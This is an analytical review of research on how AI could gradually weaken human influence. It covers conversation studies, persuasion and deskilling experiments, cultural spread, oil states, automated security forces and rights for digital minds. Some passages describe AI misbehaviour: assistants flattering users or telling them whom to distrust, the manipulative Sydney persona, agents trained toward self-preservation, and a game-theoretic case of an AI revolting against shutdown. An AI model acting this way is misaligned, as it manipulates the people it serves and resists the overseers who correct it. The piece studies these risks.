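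*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) was the first large study of how advice from an AI assistant might weaken people's control over their own lives. The researchers used software that protects users' privacy to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic.

"Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage" calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. In one of its examples, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might wrongly tell them that the land is scrub, pressure them into valuing the jobs above the trees, or draft a public comment that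 misstates their view, which they send because they are short of time.

Because the transcripts rarely show what users value or do afterwards, the study mostly measures the *potential* for each kind of harm. The most common severe kind was potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Signs of severe vulnerability, such as a personal crisis, appeared in about one in 300. The study treats vulnerability as a factor that makes harm more likely, not as disempowerment in itself. Rates were highest in conversations about personal matters such as relationships, lifestyle and health.

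Even a low rate can affect many people. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users when the study appeared. If each user had one conversation a week and one conversation in a thousand carried severe potential, there would be more than 800,000 such conversations a week.

In one pattern, the assistant wrote romantic messages for users over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and specified which emojis to use and how many hours to wait before replying. In others, it confirmed stories of persecution or called a user's partner "toxic" without asking what the user wanted. Some users later regretted sending the messages, and the researchers quote phrases such as "it wasn't me".

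Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Developers train AI systems partly on such ratings, often through a preference model, a second system that learns to predict which answer people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues found that even a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes chose the more disempowering one. Conversations with moderate or severe potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May. The researchers don't know why, but the people who give feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI with more personal problems.

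A chat transcript cannot show what would have happened without the chat. A user who gets bad marriage advice from Claude might have gotten worse advice from a friend. A single transcript also shows little of a habit that builds over months, and it leaves out the conversations the user no longer has with other people.

The definition also leaves out much of the influence that could pass to digital minds. Sharma and colleagues do not count deference in itself, or the loss of a skill such as navigating by the stars once everyone has GPS. The doctor who always follows the better adviser has accurate beliefs and acts on sound values, so the doctor is not disempowered under this definition. If a billion people followed good advice from the same few AI systems, situational disempowerment could be zero even though most of the influence over their choices had passed to those systems.

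### Persuasion, skill and variety

Unlike the transcripts, experiments can measure AI's effect by comparing people who used it with people who did not. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Additional training increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual had a smaller effect. The models persuaded mainly by giving a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate.

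Participants had agreed to hold the conversation, so the effect would probably be smaller on people who could ignore it. The experiment is also better evidence of owners' influence than of digital minds' influence, because whoever trains the model picks the side it argues for, and the influence of an owned system goes to its owner.

Advice from AI can also weaken people's ability to judge it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools and gave half of them an AI assistant. The group with AI scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the other group, and did not finish the task significantly faster. AI users who asked for explanations did better than those who had the assistant write the code, although they may have been keener to learn.

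*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports signs of a similar loss among experienced doctors. At four Polish clinics, doctors working without AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may have contributed to the drop. If the loss is real, the doctors became worse at the checking they would need to do if the AI failed.

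People may also stop acquiring skills before AI has taken over the work, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. A student who expects AI to do most translation in ten years has less reason to spend four years learning Japanese, and an employer has less reason to pay for the course. Fewer people can then check an AI translator, even if it turns out to be worse than expected, and it becomes harder to return the work to people later.

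Evidence is mixed on whether AI makes people's ideas less varied. *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) examined experiments in which some people used ChatGPT to come up with ideas. In one task, inventing a toy from a brick and a fan, nine people working separately gave their toy the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle". *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2025), however, found that people who saw many AI-written examples among other people's ideas produced a more varied collection of ideas, though their individual ideas were no more creative.

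The results probably differ because the toy inventors each asked the same system for an answer, while Ashkinaze's participants saw AI ideas mixed in with others and then had to think of their own. Everyday use is closer to the toy experiment. A student stuck on an essay will usually ask one assistant for help and take one of its first few suggestions.

### Culture without human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a similar shift could affect culture as a whole. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) restates their argument in terms of cultural evolution. Beliefs, stories, customs and styles compete for attention, and until now they have spread only through people who believe or enjoy them and pass them on. An idea that badly harms the people who hold it tends to disappear with their community. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the United States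 in the nineteenth century and have only a handful today.

AI systems could weaken this filter by writing the songs, stories and arguments, by selecting which ones people see, as recommendation software already does, and by replacing the friends, teachers and opponents with whom people work out what they think. A song could then become popular without any person having written, recommended or discussed it. Human listeners would still have to like it, but no person would have to like what AI systems make for other AI systems.

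AI also speeds up the competition between ideas. A human community may take generations to learn that an idea is harmful and develop what Sahoo calls cultural "antibodies" against it, but AI systems can test thousands of versions of a message in a day. Developers then train later systems on text that includes the successful versions.

Sahoo's main example is Sydney, a moody and manipulative character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Nobody had programmed it. Users tried to bring it out, journalists wrote about it, and their articles became possible training data for later models. Researchers could then prompt models from other companies to behave similarly. Sahoo concludes that the training loop itself spread the character without human help, but people did much of the spreading because they found Sydney fascinating, and researchers had to prompt the later models to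 imitate it. Microsoft also cut the length of conversations within days. The case is good evidence that a pattern can pass between AI systems through the public record, though only weak evidence that this can happen without human help.

Better evidence that AI affects human culture comes from everyday speech. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura and colleagues, 2024) found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", became more common in people's talks after its release. The change is harmless, but people picked up a habit from a machine and passed it on by speaking. Nobody has yet shown a belief or moral value spreading this way on a similar scale.

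The human filter was never very strong, which weakens the argument somewhat. Chinese families injured their daughters by binding their feet for centuries because they thought it improved the girls' chances of marriage, and cigarettes spread around the world while killing many smokers. For now, AI systems also depend on human customers, engineers and power stations, so a culture that ruined human society would ruin the AI industry too. This protection would fade as digital minds took over the work and did more of the spending.

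Companies have a reason to keep their products appealing to people, so human approval still acts as a partial filter. But the thumbs-up ratings in *Who's in Charge?* suggest that people sometimes approve of conversations they may later regret. Selection by approval could therefore favour flattering companions and confident gurus as reliably as useful ideas.

Sahoo considers cultural loss especially dangerous because people might not notice it. People know when they lose a job, but when a culture changes what they want, it also changes how they judge the result. The worry is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, since contentment could count as evidence of capture. People have also always acquired many of their wants from parents, priests and advertisers.

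Sahoo proposes a way to measure the change without relying on how people feel about it. A Cultural Human Influence Index would combine four scores:

*index = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity*

The index's first three components measure how much widely consumed work people create, how many decisions about distribution they make, and how much they interact with one another instead of with AI. The fourth compares the variety of AI-made and AI-selected culture with that of human work. The weights add up to one, and citizens' assemblies would help set them. If the weights are equal and the share of popular stories and music made by people falls from 90% to 50%, the index drops by ten percentage points, even when audiences freely choose the AI-made work and enjoy it more.

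## Why institutions answer to people, and what weakens the tie

Governments and companies often treat people badly, but they are seldom able to ruin everyone. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons. One is explicit control, the deliberate steps people take to steer an institution, such as voting, boycotting a product or going on strike. The other is an implicit tie that exists because institutions cannot run without people. Whether or not its clerks could vote, a ministry that let them starve would soon have nobody to do its work.

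Much explicit control depends on the implicit tie. A strike by train drivers works because the trains stop. If software drives the trains, the drivers can still strike, but the trains will keep running. An election removes a government only if officials, police and soldiers act on the result. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that the implicit tie may matter more than elections do, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

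The theory is hard to test because nobody can study a state that runs without people, so the historical evidence is indirect. Drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that states extended schooling and political rights largely because they needed capable workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later. Many other things changed in those countries over the same period, so the examples make the tie plausible but don't show how strong it is.

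### Tax revenue

People fund most governments. In the United States, individual income and payroll taxes make up more than four-fifths of federal revenue. A government that depends on these taxes has a reason to keep people healthy, educated and in work. It also needs their goodwill, because no tax office could force everyone to pay at once.

If AI systems do most of the work, the government can tax the companies that own them instead of taxing workers. Suppose it bans opposition parties, and people respond by working less, hiding income or emigrating, so that the tax they pay falls by 10%. The government loses 9% of its revenue if people pay 90% of all tax, but only 0.6% if they pay 6%. In the second case it has little financial reason to leave the opposition alone, though it may have other reasons.

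Consumption taxes would not be enough to restore the tie if people lived on payments from the state. The government would only be collecting some of its own money back, and it could respond to a tax revolt by cutting the payments.

### Evidence from oil states

The closest real examples are rentier states, which rely mainly on outside income such as oil revenue. A government with oil can leave its citizens untaxed and buy the loyalty of the army and the leading families. Kulveit and colleagues use these states to illustrate what AI revenue might do, but they don't examine the evidence, which political scientists have debated for 25 years.

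In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he controlled for income and several other factors. He found some support for three explanations: oil-rich governments tax little and spend freely, they build stronger security forces, and fewer of their citizens move into the industrial and service jobs that tend to make people harder to rule.

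Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, though, and a comparison between countries cannot account for all of them. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time, some as far back as 1800, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). If oil harms democracy, a country that comes to rely more on oil should become less democratic than it would otherwise have been. They found no such pattern over the long run, and some of their results suggested the opposite.

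Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They agreed that oil might have done no harm before the 1970s, but found that since about 1980 it has clearly made autocracies less likely to become democracies. Their explanation is that foreign companies took most of the profit until governments in developing countries seized control of their oil industries in the 1970s. Anar Ahmadov pooled the results of earlier studies in *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2014) and also found a negative link between oil and democracy overall, though the link varied a good deal between regions.

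The recent evidence favours a link, but mainly in countries that were already autocracies. Norway had long been a democracy when it found its first large oil field in 1969, and it still is one. The governments likely to collect the most AI revenue at first include some long-established democracies, so Norway may be a better guide for them than Saudi Arabia.

If Andersen and Ross are right about the 1970s, oil profits weakened the tie between citizens and governments only once governments received them, so it also matters who receives the profits from AI. If AI companies kept them, the companies would become more independent of people, while the government would still need its taxpayers or would come to depend on the companies.

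Thad Dunning argued in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil can even help democracy. When a state can pay for schools and pensions out of oil revenue, the rich have less to fear from poor voters and less reason to support a coup. This argument does not carry over easily to AI, because a government can raise oil revenue without taxing the rich, while a tax on AI companies falls on some of the richest people in the country.

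The largest difference between oil and AI is that oil replaces people only as taxpayers. Even the richest oil state needs soldiers, police officers, clerks and engineers, and it has to keep enough of them loyal, including those it hires from abroad. Its citizens could also go back to paying taxes if the oil ran out. AI could replace the soldiers and clerks too, and people whose skills had lost their value could not easily fund the state again. Oil states therefore provide moderate evidence that governments listen less to people when they need less tax from them, but almost no evidence about what happens when governments also need less of their work.

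### Security forces

Soldiers and police officers give a government their labour and their willingness to obey. A government that treats its forces badly, or harms the part of the population they come from, risks a coup, or a revolt that the army does nothing to stop. Individual soldiers can also refuse an order.

People have gained rights before because they were needed as fighters. In *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (Myerson 2024), the economist Roger Myerson describes newcomers who arrived in traditional villages with no claim to land and lived by their labour. While a village faced attack from its neighbours, the old families had good reason to offer full citizenship to everyone who would help defend it. Once a larger state kept the peace, the old families no longer needed that help, and the newcomers' descendants could become a permanent landless class. Myerson's account is partly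 theoretical, but it describes the loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear, except that a distant army, rather than AI, makes people's help unnecessary.

Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers, and AI surveillance could find the organisers of a protest before it begins. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* warns that militaries may design such weapons to follow orders without scruple, which would rule out mutiny. A commander or a foreign government might also secretly make the systems loyal to them.

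Copying makes refusal less likely even if each system has something like a conscience. Suppose it takes twenty units to carry out an unlawful order, and each unit's human commander has a 10% chance of refusing. If the commanders decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the units are instead commanded by twenty copies of one model, which also has a 10% chance of refusing, and the copies receive the same instructions, they will probably all decide the same way, so the chance of any refusal stays near 10%. Real officers influence one another, so 88% is too high, but they still differ more than copies do. But when the copies do refuse, nobody carries out the order, so a model that reliably refused unlawful orders would restrain a government better than soldiers have.

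Whoever trains the model largely decides how it responds, so some of the soldiers' power to refuse passes to the supplier. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 is an early example. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

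Courts have disagreed about this. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

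The dispute was about terms of use, and no model refused an order in the field. Still, the dispute suggests that a supplier's refusal is easier to overcome than an army's. A government can look for another supplier or build its own model, but it cannot replace all its soldiers in a few months. It is also debatable whether a company should have the power to refuse a government. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) lists the concentration of authority in model providers among the ways AI could damage democratic institutions, and voters can't dismiss Anthropic's managers, just as they can't dismiss a general.

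### Officials and courts

Officials and judges contribute judgement as well as labour. A benefits officer may overlook a late form because the applicant has just left hospital, and a judge may read a badly written law in the way that does least harm. They can also leak information, object or work slowly when a minister asks for something outrageous. People can question and sometimes sue them.

AI systems could draft laws, score applications and decide cases. Governments have good reasons to want this, since software runs at all hours, applies rules consistently and does not take bribes. Human officials can use their discretion to favour relatives or punish people they dislike. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that officials who cannot build power bases or act on their convictions are also more useful to a ruler who wants control. They add that laws written by AI could become too complicated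 for anyone to use without another AI system, so people could no longer defend their own rights in court.

One of the best-documented cases of AI in government decisions comes from the Netherlands. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how, from 2013, the tax authority used a self-learning model to assign risk scores to applications for childcare benefits. Not having Dutch nationality raised the score. Officials reviewed the riskiest applications by hand, but they could not see why the system had flagged a family. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded that they repay benefits, in some cases tens of thousands of euros.

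The reviewing officials still had the authority to clear a family, but they had no explanation they could dispute, so the review protected parents much less than it should have. But people caused much of the harm directly by writing the harsh repayment rules and deciding to enforce them. Explicit control also worked eventually. Parents, lawyers, journalists and members of parliament exposed the scandal, and the government resigned in January 2021, about eight years after the model came into use.

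The argument from implicit control does not require states to do without officials entirely. A government that can run its tax office with fifty people instead of fifty thousand has to keep only those fifty content. The argument is therefore compatible with Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi's claim in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that even artificial general intelligence offers no promise of a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

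AI could also strengthen explicit control. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, expects that citizens could use AI agents to check whether politicians' claims fit the evidence and their own past statements, which now takes time and expertise. He also describes a darker scenario in which the state watches everyone, as in Orwell's *1984*. Checking politicians' claims would help most while elections still decide who governs, because people who can't remove a minister gain little from knowing that the minister lied.

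Making participation easier also has drawbacks. If a campaign group can send a planning office 10,000 differently worded objections in an afternoon, the office will need AI to read them, and a resident who spent an evening writing one will have less influence than before.

### Company management

Employees have influence over a company partly because they know things head office does not. A shop manager who knows the students leave town in June will order less beer that month, regardless of the national plan. If an AI system can predict this from sales and term dates, head office can place the order itself. The company then loses an employee who could quietly ignore a foolish instruction, warn a regulator about a dangerous one, or threaten to quit.

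MIT researchers studied the early stages of this change in more than 20 companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. They interviewed executives, managers and employees between 2023 and 2025, according to MIT Sloan. The companies used generative AI mainly to speed up near-routine work, to predict what in-house experts would say, and to help beginners with complex tasks. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah 2026) reports that workers moved from doing tasks to supervising them. Some customer service staff, for example, now oversee a chatbot's conversation with a customer instead of talking to the customer themselves.

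The new supervisory jobs could be better or worse than the old ones. Armstrong and Shah compare the well-paid operators of nuclear power stations with factory machine operators, who often earn less and do duller work. They found that some tools reduced the skills workers needed, while others required as much expertise as before, or more. Companies made very different choices about how to use the same technology, so Armstrong and Shah reject the idea that employers can only adapt to it.

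The study is good evidence that supervision is replacing hands-on work in these companies, but it did not measure whether workers lost bargaining power. The most mature projects often needed support and advice from experts in the process, who presumably had some leverage while their employers needed them to get the system working. The interviews also ended in 2025, before companies had much experience with AI agents that carry out long tasks alone.

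Supervision gives people influence only if they have the time and skill to disagree. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes a position paper from August in which Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi warn that users may pay less attention when an AI agent keeps asking for approval, and may lose the skills to supervise it. If an agent asks for approval 400 times a day and each request takes one minute to read properly, the supervisor needs almost seven hours to read them all. A busy supervisor will approve most of them unread, and an employer who notices this has a good argument for abolishing the job.

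### How losses spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy institution can't be relied on to correct a failing one, because influence passes between the economy, the state and culture whether or not it helps people. Voters could tell the government to protect workers from companies, for example, but companies can influence both the government and voters. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to shape both laws and public attitudes to smoking. A company that profits from replacing workers can likewise lobby for rules that make replacement easier, and then spend the extra profit on more lobbying.

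A remedy can also shift the burden from one institution to another. Suppose a woman earns $50,000 a year and pays $10,000 in tax. The government relies on her taxes, so she can put pressure on it by working less or moving abroad. If AI takes her job and the state pays her $50,000 a year from a tax on AI companies, her income has not fallen, but she now depends on the government for it and has lost that leverage, because the government no longer relies on her taxes.

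The same thing can happen with other remedies. If a government regulates AI-made news and entertainment to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they hear about the government. If a country gives voters more direct power over the state, anyone who can use AI to sway voters also gains more direct power over it.

Pensioners are a partial counterexample. Most have stopped working and many live largely on state payments, yet politicians court them because they vote in large numbers. Explicit control, such as voting, can evidently protect a group whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live in states that still depend on people of working age, who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. Their case makes it more likely that votes could protect people for a time after most jobs were gone, but it doesn't show that votes would be enough once the police and the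 civil service were automated too.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) tries to model how losses in one domain worsen losses in others. In the model, AI systems draw attention to dramatic crises, and governments use up the money and analysts they need for slower problems. Officials then delegate more decisions to AI and lose the skills to question it, until rebuilding those skills costs more than any government will pay. The simulation reaches that point in 15 to 20 years without safeguards, and in 25 to 35 years if people can contest decisions and important issues get a guaranteed share of attention.

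These dates follow from assumptions about how quickly skills decay and how strongly each loss causes the next. Sahoo did not estimate either from the record of real governments, so the dates are not forecasts. The model is more useful as a description of how a safeguard might fail, since the right to contest a decision does little good if nobody is left who understands the decision.

### Myerson on local politics

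Myerson's *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) offers a different account of who would gain influence. It starts from the covid-19 pandemic, which split workers into two groups. "Networkers" could work from home because they received information, thought about it and sent out more information. "Caretakers" had to go out because they looked after patients, buildings or machines in a particular place. AI can in principle replace any networker, since all their work already passes through a computer.

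Myerson thinks this would reverse a long trend. Nineteenth-century motors replaced muscle, while the telegraph and later electronics made human thought more useful by carrying information over long distances. Large organisations then hired huge numbers of educated people to process that information, and this new middle class may have helped democracy spread. If AI does this work, companies and government departments can grow larger while fewer people direct them. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) also thinks AI could differ from earlier automation, partly because it replaces thinking and can spread worldwide.

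Myerson fears that this concentration of power could undermine political institutions unless countries strengthen their local foundations. In his 2024 paper, he argues that these foundations matter because a national leader wins power with the help of supporters who expect a reward, and is then tempted to withhold it. Supporters can prevent this only if they meet regularly, share information and are still strong enough to remove the leader. In a democracy, local groups across the country have that strength because they elect the national assembly, and a successful mayor can become a rival for the national leadership. In an autocracy, local leaders owe their position to the ruler.

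National governments have also needed local people for their knowledge. To settle a dispute over whether a farmer let his goats onto a neighbour's field, officials in the capital need to ask people who live nearby. Myerson concludes that property rights depend on the agreement of local communities as well as on national law. AI could weaken this dependence too, because a government with cheap cameras and software to monitor them might settle the dispute without asking anyone in the village.

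Myerson agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that replacing people can weaken their political position, but in his account the influence goes first to a small number of human directors, not to AI systems. He also implies that caretakers would keep their leverage longer than office workers. A town council that depends on nurses, bus mechanics and teachers might therefore answer to people for some time after the national tax office had stopped. That protection would last only until robots could do the caretaking as well.

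His modest proposals include a tax on AI to subsidise education, because employers will otherwise prefer improving machines to training staff who may later demand higher pay. He would direct the subsidies especially to places where so many jobs disappear that children grow up without seeing adults at work. He also thinks the countries that adopt AI first need the most caution, since they can't learn from other countries' mistakes.

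### Resistance and conflict

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes the broader criticism that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers while society slides toward disaster. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways one loss leads to another, but hardly any in which a loss provokes a reaction that slows the process.

Workers have often reacted this way. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded limits on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. He imagines politics dividing between an "AI-loyalist" bloc, whose members earn their living from the industry, and a resistance movement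 of people who have lost work or independence to it.

Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union, with its stronger tradition of protecting workers, might soften the shock. China's government could restrict AI to keep its own control, and the United States has mostly left the industry alone. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to push them all in the same direction. National differences and competition both matter, but Jedlička does not show that the differences would survive if the fastest adopter also became much richer and better armed.

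His most original idea is the "social singularity", a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect a breakthrough in AI. A rumour that a bank will fail can ruin it by making depositors withdraw their money. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI will soon take over most work could lead to strikes, bans or a revolution before any system can do that work. Predicting gradual disempowerment could therefore help prevent it, or could make things worse, for example if governments expecting a revolt rushed to automate their armies.

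Jedlička's criticism seriously weakens the claims that losses of influence mainly reinforce one another and that they end in a "global and permanent" loss. He does not deny the argument's first step, that a government needs people less when machines can do their work. He is also not quite fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss protest and revolution but expect AI surveillance and policing to suppress them.

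Resistance can also fail. By Jedlička's own account, the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and a government that crushes a revolt can end up stronger. The order in which institutions automate may therefore matter a good deal. If office workers lose their jobs while human soldiers and police officers still face the crowds, a protest movement has a reasonable chance, because some of those soldiers will have unemployed brothers and sisters. If the security forces automate first, the movement has to win over the people who control the machines.

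## Legal rights and votes for digital minds

Firms and governments usually hand work to machines because they are cheaper or better. People could also hand influence to digital minds because they think the minds deserve it. Lucius Caviola, who studies how people think about digital minds, has described how this might happen. He distinguishes willing servants, which don't mind having an owner or an off-switch, from self-determining digital minds, which want freedom, pay and rights of their own. A self-determining mind would ask to keep its earnings, and many people might agree that it should keep them.

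People would lose influence with each right they granted these minds, even if the minds were kind, honest and much like us. Caviola says he is very unsure how plausible this scenario is.

### Why anyone would make a mind that wants rights

A company that sells labour has little reason to build a worker that can resign, but Caviola lists several groups who might want more independent digital minds. Someone lonely may find a companion's affection hollow if the companion has no wishes of its own. A widow who orders a digital copy of her husband would notice if it did not care whether she switched it off. People who upload themselves would want to stay free, and most parents of a digital child would want the same for their child. Some people may think it wrong to design a mind that enjoys servitude, and press companies to stop making them.

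Self-determining minds could also appear by accident. An AI agent with a long task does better if it keeps itself running and holds on to resources, so training might produce something like a wish for independence. Minds made to be willing servants might come to value freedom after many rounds of copying and reflection if their preferences are flexible.

Uploads are the most convincing case, because a faithful copy of a person would want what the person wanted. But they depend on brain emulation, which is probably decades away. Companions could come much sooner, though it is less clear that customers want them to be free. When Caviola asked the companion app Replika in October 2024, it claimed to want self-determination, but it did not insist. Many customers may be satisfied with a companion like that, and its maker would prefer it to one that leaves.

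Once digital minds exist, they could gain rights in several ways. Voters might decide that owning them is slavery. A court might interpret an existing law on discrimination or personhood as covering them before any parliament had debated the question. A government might find it convenient to let them sign contracts, as it does with companies. Digital minds might also refuse to work until they were given the rights they wanted. Once granted, these rights could be difficult to withdraw.

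Property rights would let digital minds buy firms and machinery, although competition among copies might leave most of them with little to save. If they could also vote, their numbers would give them political power. Caviola adds that some digital minds might be more fanatically committed to a cause than any human has been, and so unusually good at building movements. Owning willing digital servants would not protect people against this political power, because the servants would probably have no vote and each owner would still have only one.

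### What experts and the public expect

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) report the most detailed forecasts of how people would respond. They surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. They counted a system as a digital mind only if it was conscious and could fare well or badly to at least roughly the same degree as a human.

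| Forecast | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Digital minds are possible in principle | 90% |
| The first exists by 2030 | 20% |
| The first exists by 2050 | 50% |
| The first exists by 2100 | 65% |
| At least 10,000 of them persistently claim a right to legal protection | 80% likely |
| At least 10,000 persistently claim civil rights | 70% likely |
| Citizens who believe digital minds exist | 60% |
| Citizens who support basic protection from harm | 50% |
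| Citizens who support civil rights as well | 30% |
| Their rights become one of the five most contentious issues in US politics | 37.5% likely |

The last six answers are predictions about the world ten years after the first digital mind is created, assuming it is an AI system created by 2040. Participants' predictions varied widely. Only a tenth of participants expected most citizens to support civil rights for digital minds.

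Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who think digital minds are likely or important, which matters most for the forecast dates. The forecasts about demands are less dramatic than they look. Participants expected digital minds to match the collective welfare capacity of a billion people within five years of the first one. In a population of a billion digital minds, 10,000 making demands would be one in 100,000, so a single company selling outspoken companions could supply them all.

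Public attitudes are mixed. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis et al., 2025) describes a 2023 US survey in which 71% agreed that sentient AI systems would deserve respect and 38% supported legal rights for them, but 69% wanted to ban sentient AI. These answers are compatible, since someone who would feel obliged to free a digital mind has a good reason not to want one made. Caviola and Saad cite another survey in which AI researchers and the US public both estimated a 50% chance of conscious AI by 2050.

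If only 30% of citizens support civil rights for digital minds, digital minds are unlikely to get them by referendum. But courts and parliaments sometimes grant rights before most citizens support them, and 30% is enough to sustain a large political movement.

### How much influence each right carries

Of the legal rights digital minds could have, protection from harm would give them the least influence. Dogs gain no influence from laws against cruelty, because people decide when to enforce them. A ban on deleting digital minds would give them more, because owners would lose their strongest threat and somebody would have to pay for storage.

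The rights to make contracts, own property and sue are much more useful together than separately. A digital translator that can sign a contract but not own anything has to give its fee to someone else. If it can own the fee but not sue, a customer can refuse to pay. With all three rights it can work, save and invest, and people it harms can sue it and collect damages. Companies already have these rights without being conscious. Law professor Lawrence Solum told NPR's Kaste (2026) that the law could similarly make AI systems "limited-purpose legal persons" that can own shares and write cheques. He would not hold today's systems criminally liable, because they lack the capacities of a moral being.

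Economic rights transfer influence slowly. In the earlier example of wealth shares, self-owning digital minds took 46 years to go from owning 1% of all wealth to owning half. They would not need a vote to have political influence in that time, since companies can't vote but can lobby and buy newspapers.

Votes transfer influence much faster, because a large population of digital minds can win the first election after the law changes. The right to hold office gives a great deal of influence to a few minds, but digital minds can also gain the power of an office without any change in the law, if the human who holds it lets them make the decisions. An unsuccessful candidate for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promised in 2024 to let a chatbot make all his decisions.

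### Economic rights as a way to keep the peace

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that people should consider giving AI systems economic rights to protect humans. If an AI system's goals differ from ours and people can retrain it or switch it off whenever they like, it has little to lose by resisting. That gives people a reason to shut it down first, which gives the system more reason to resist. Both sides would be better off at peace, but neither can count on the other to keep it, so they face a prisoner's dilemma.

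A promise not to harm the system does not help much, because people could break it whenever it suited them. Contracts and property work better because they let people and the system make many small trades. Each side gains from every trade and would lose all future trades by attacking the other.

Suppose a system has a 10% chance of winning a revolt, and winning is worth 1,000 to it while losing is worth nothing. Revolting is then worth 100 on average. If the system owns nothing and people may delete it tomorrow, peace is worth close to zero, so it revolts. If it can keep earnings worth 150, it does better to keep trading. But if it later becomes strong enough to have a 20% chance of winning, revolting is worth 200, and earnings of 150 are no longer enough to make peace the better choice.

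The main objection is that these rights would speed up the human decline they are meant to make safe. As a system grows stronger, it needs more income to stay peaceful, and it can use that income to become stronger still. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) lists this among the risks and adds that nobody yet knows how much legal incentives would influence an AI system's behaviour.

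Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, reply that without such rights, the profits from automation may well go to a few AI companies. They add that governments could tax AI-run businesses and give the money to people who lose their jobs, and that people would still have the vote. They also expect businesses that profit from trade to help stop any system that attacks. The comparison with a few rich companies is fair, but the rest of the reply depends on elections continuing to work after people have lost most of their economic influence, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. Economic rights probably lower the risk of sudden conflict but speed up the gradual transfer of influence.

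### Twenty million copies at the polls

In a country with 10 million human voters, a wealthy sponsor could run 20 million copies of one digital mind. If each copy had a vote, the copies would cast two-thirds of all votes and could win any election without any human support. If all the copies shared one vote, they would cast only one of 10,000,001 votes.

The sponsor needs far fewer than 20 million copies. If people split 55% to 45% over a new tax, the winning side leads by a million votes, so slightly more than a million copies voting together can reverse the result. An AI system that needs half of an H100 chip uses about 7 cents of electricity an hour. Running a million of them for an hour on election day would therefore cost about $70,000 in electricity, plus the hire of half a million chips. If the sponsor trained the copies to vote a certain way, the sponsor would in effect decide the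 result.

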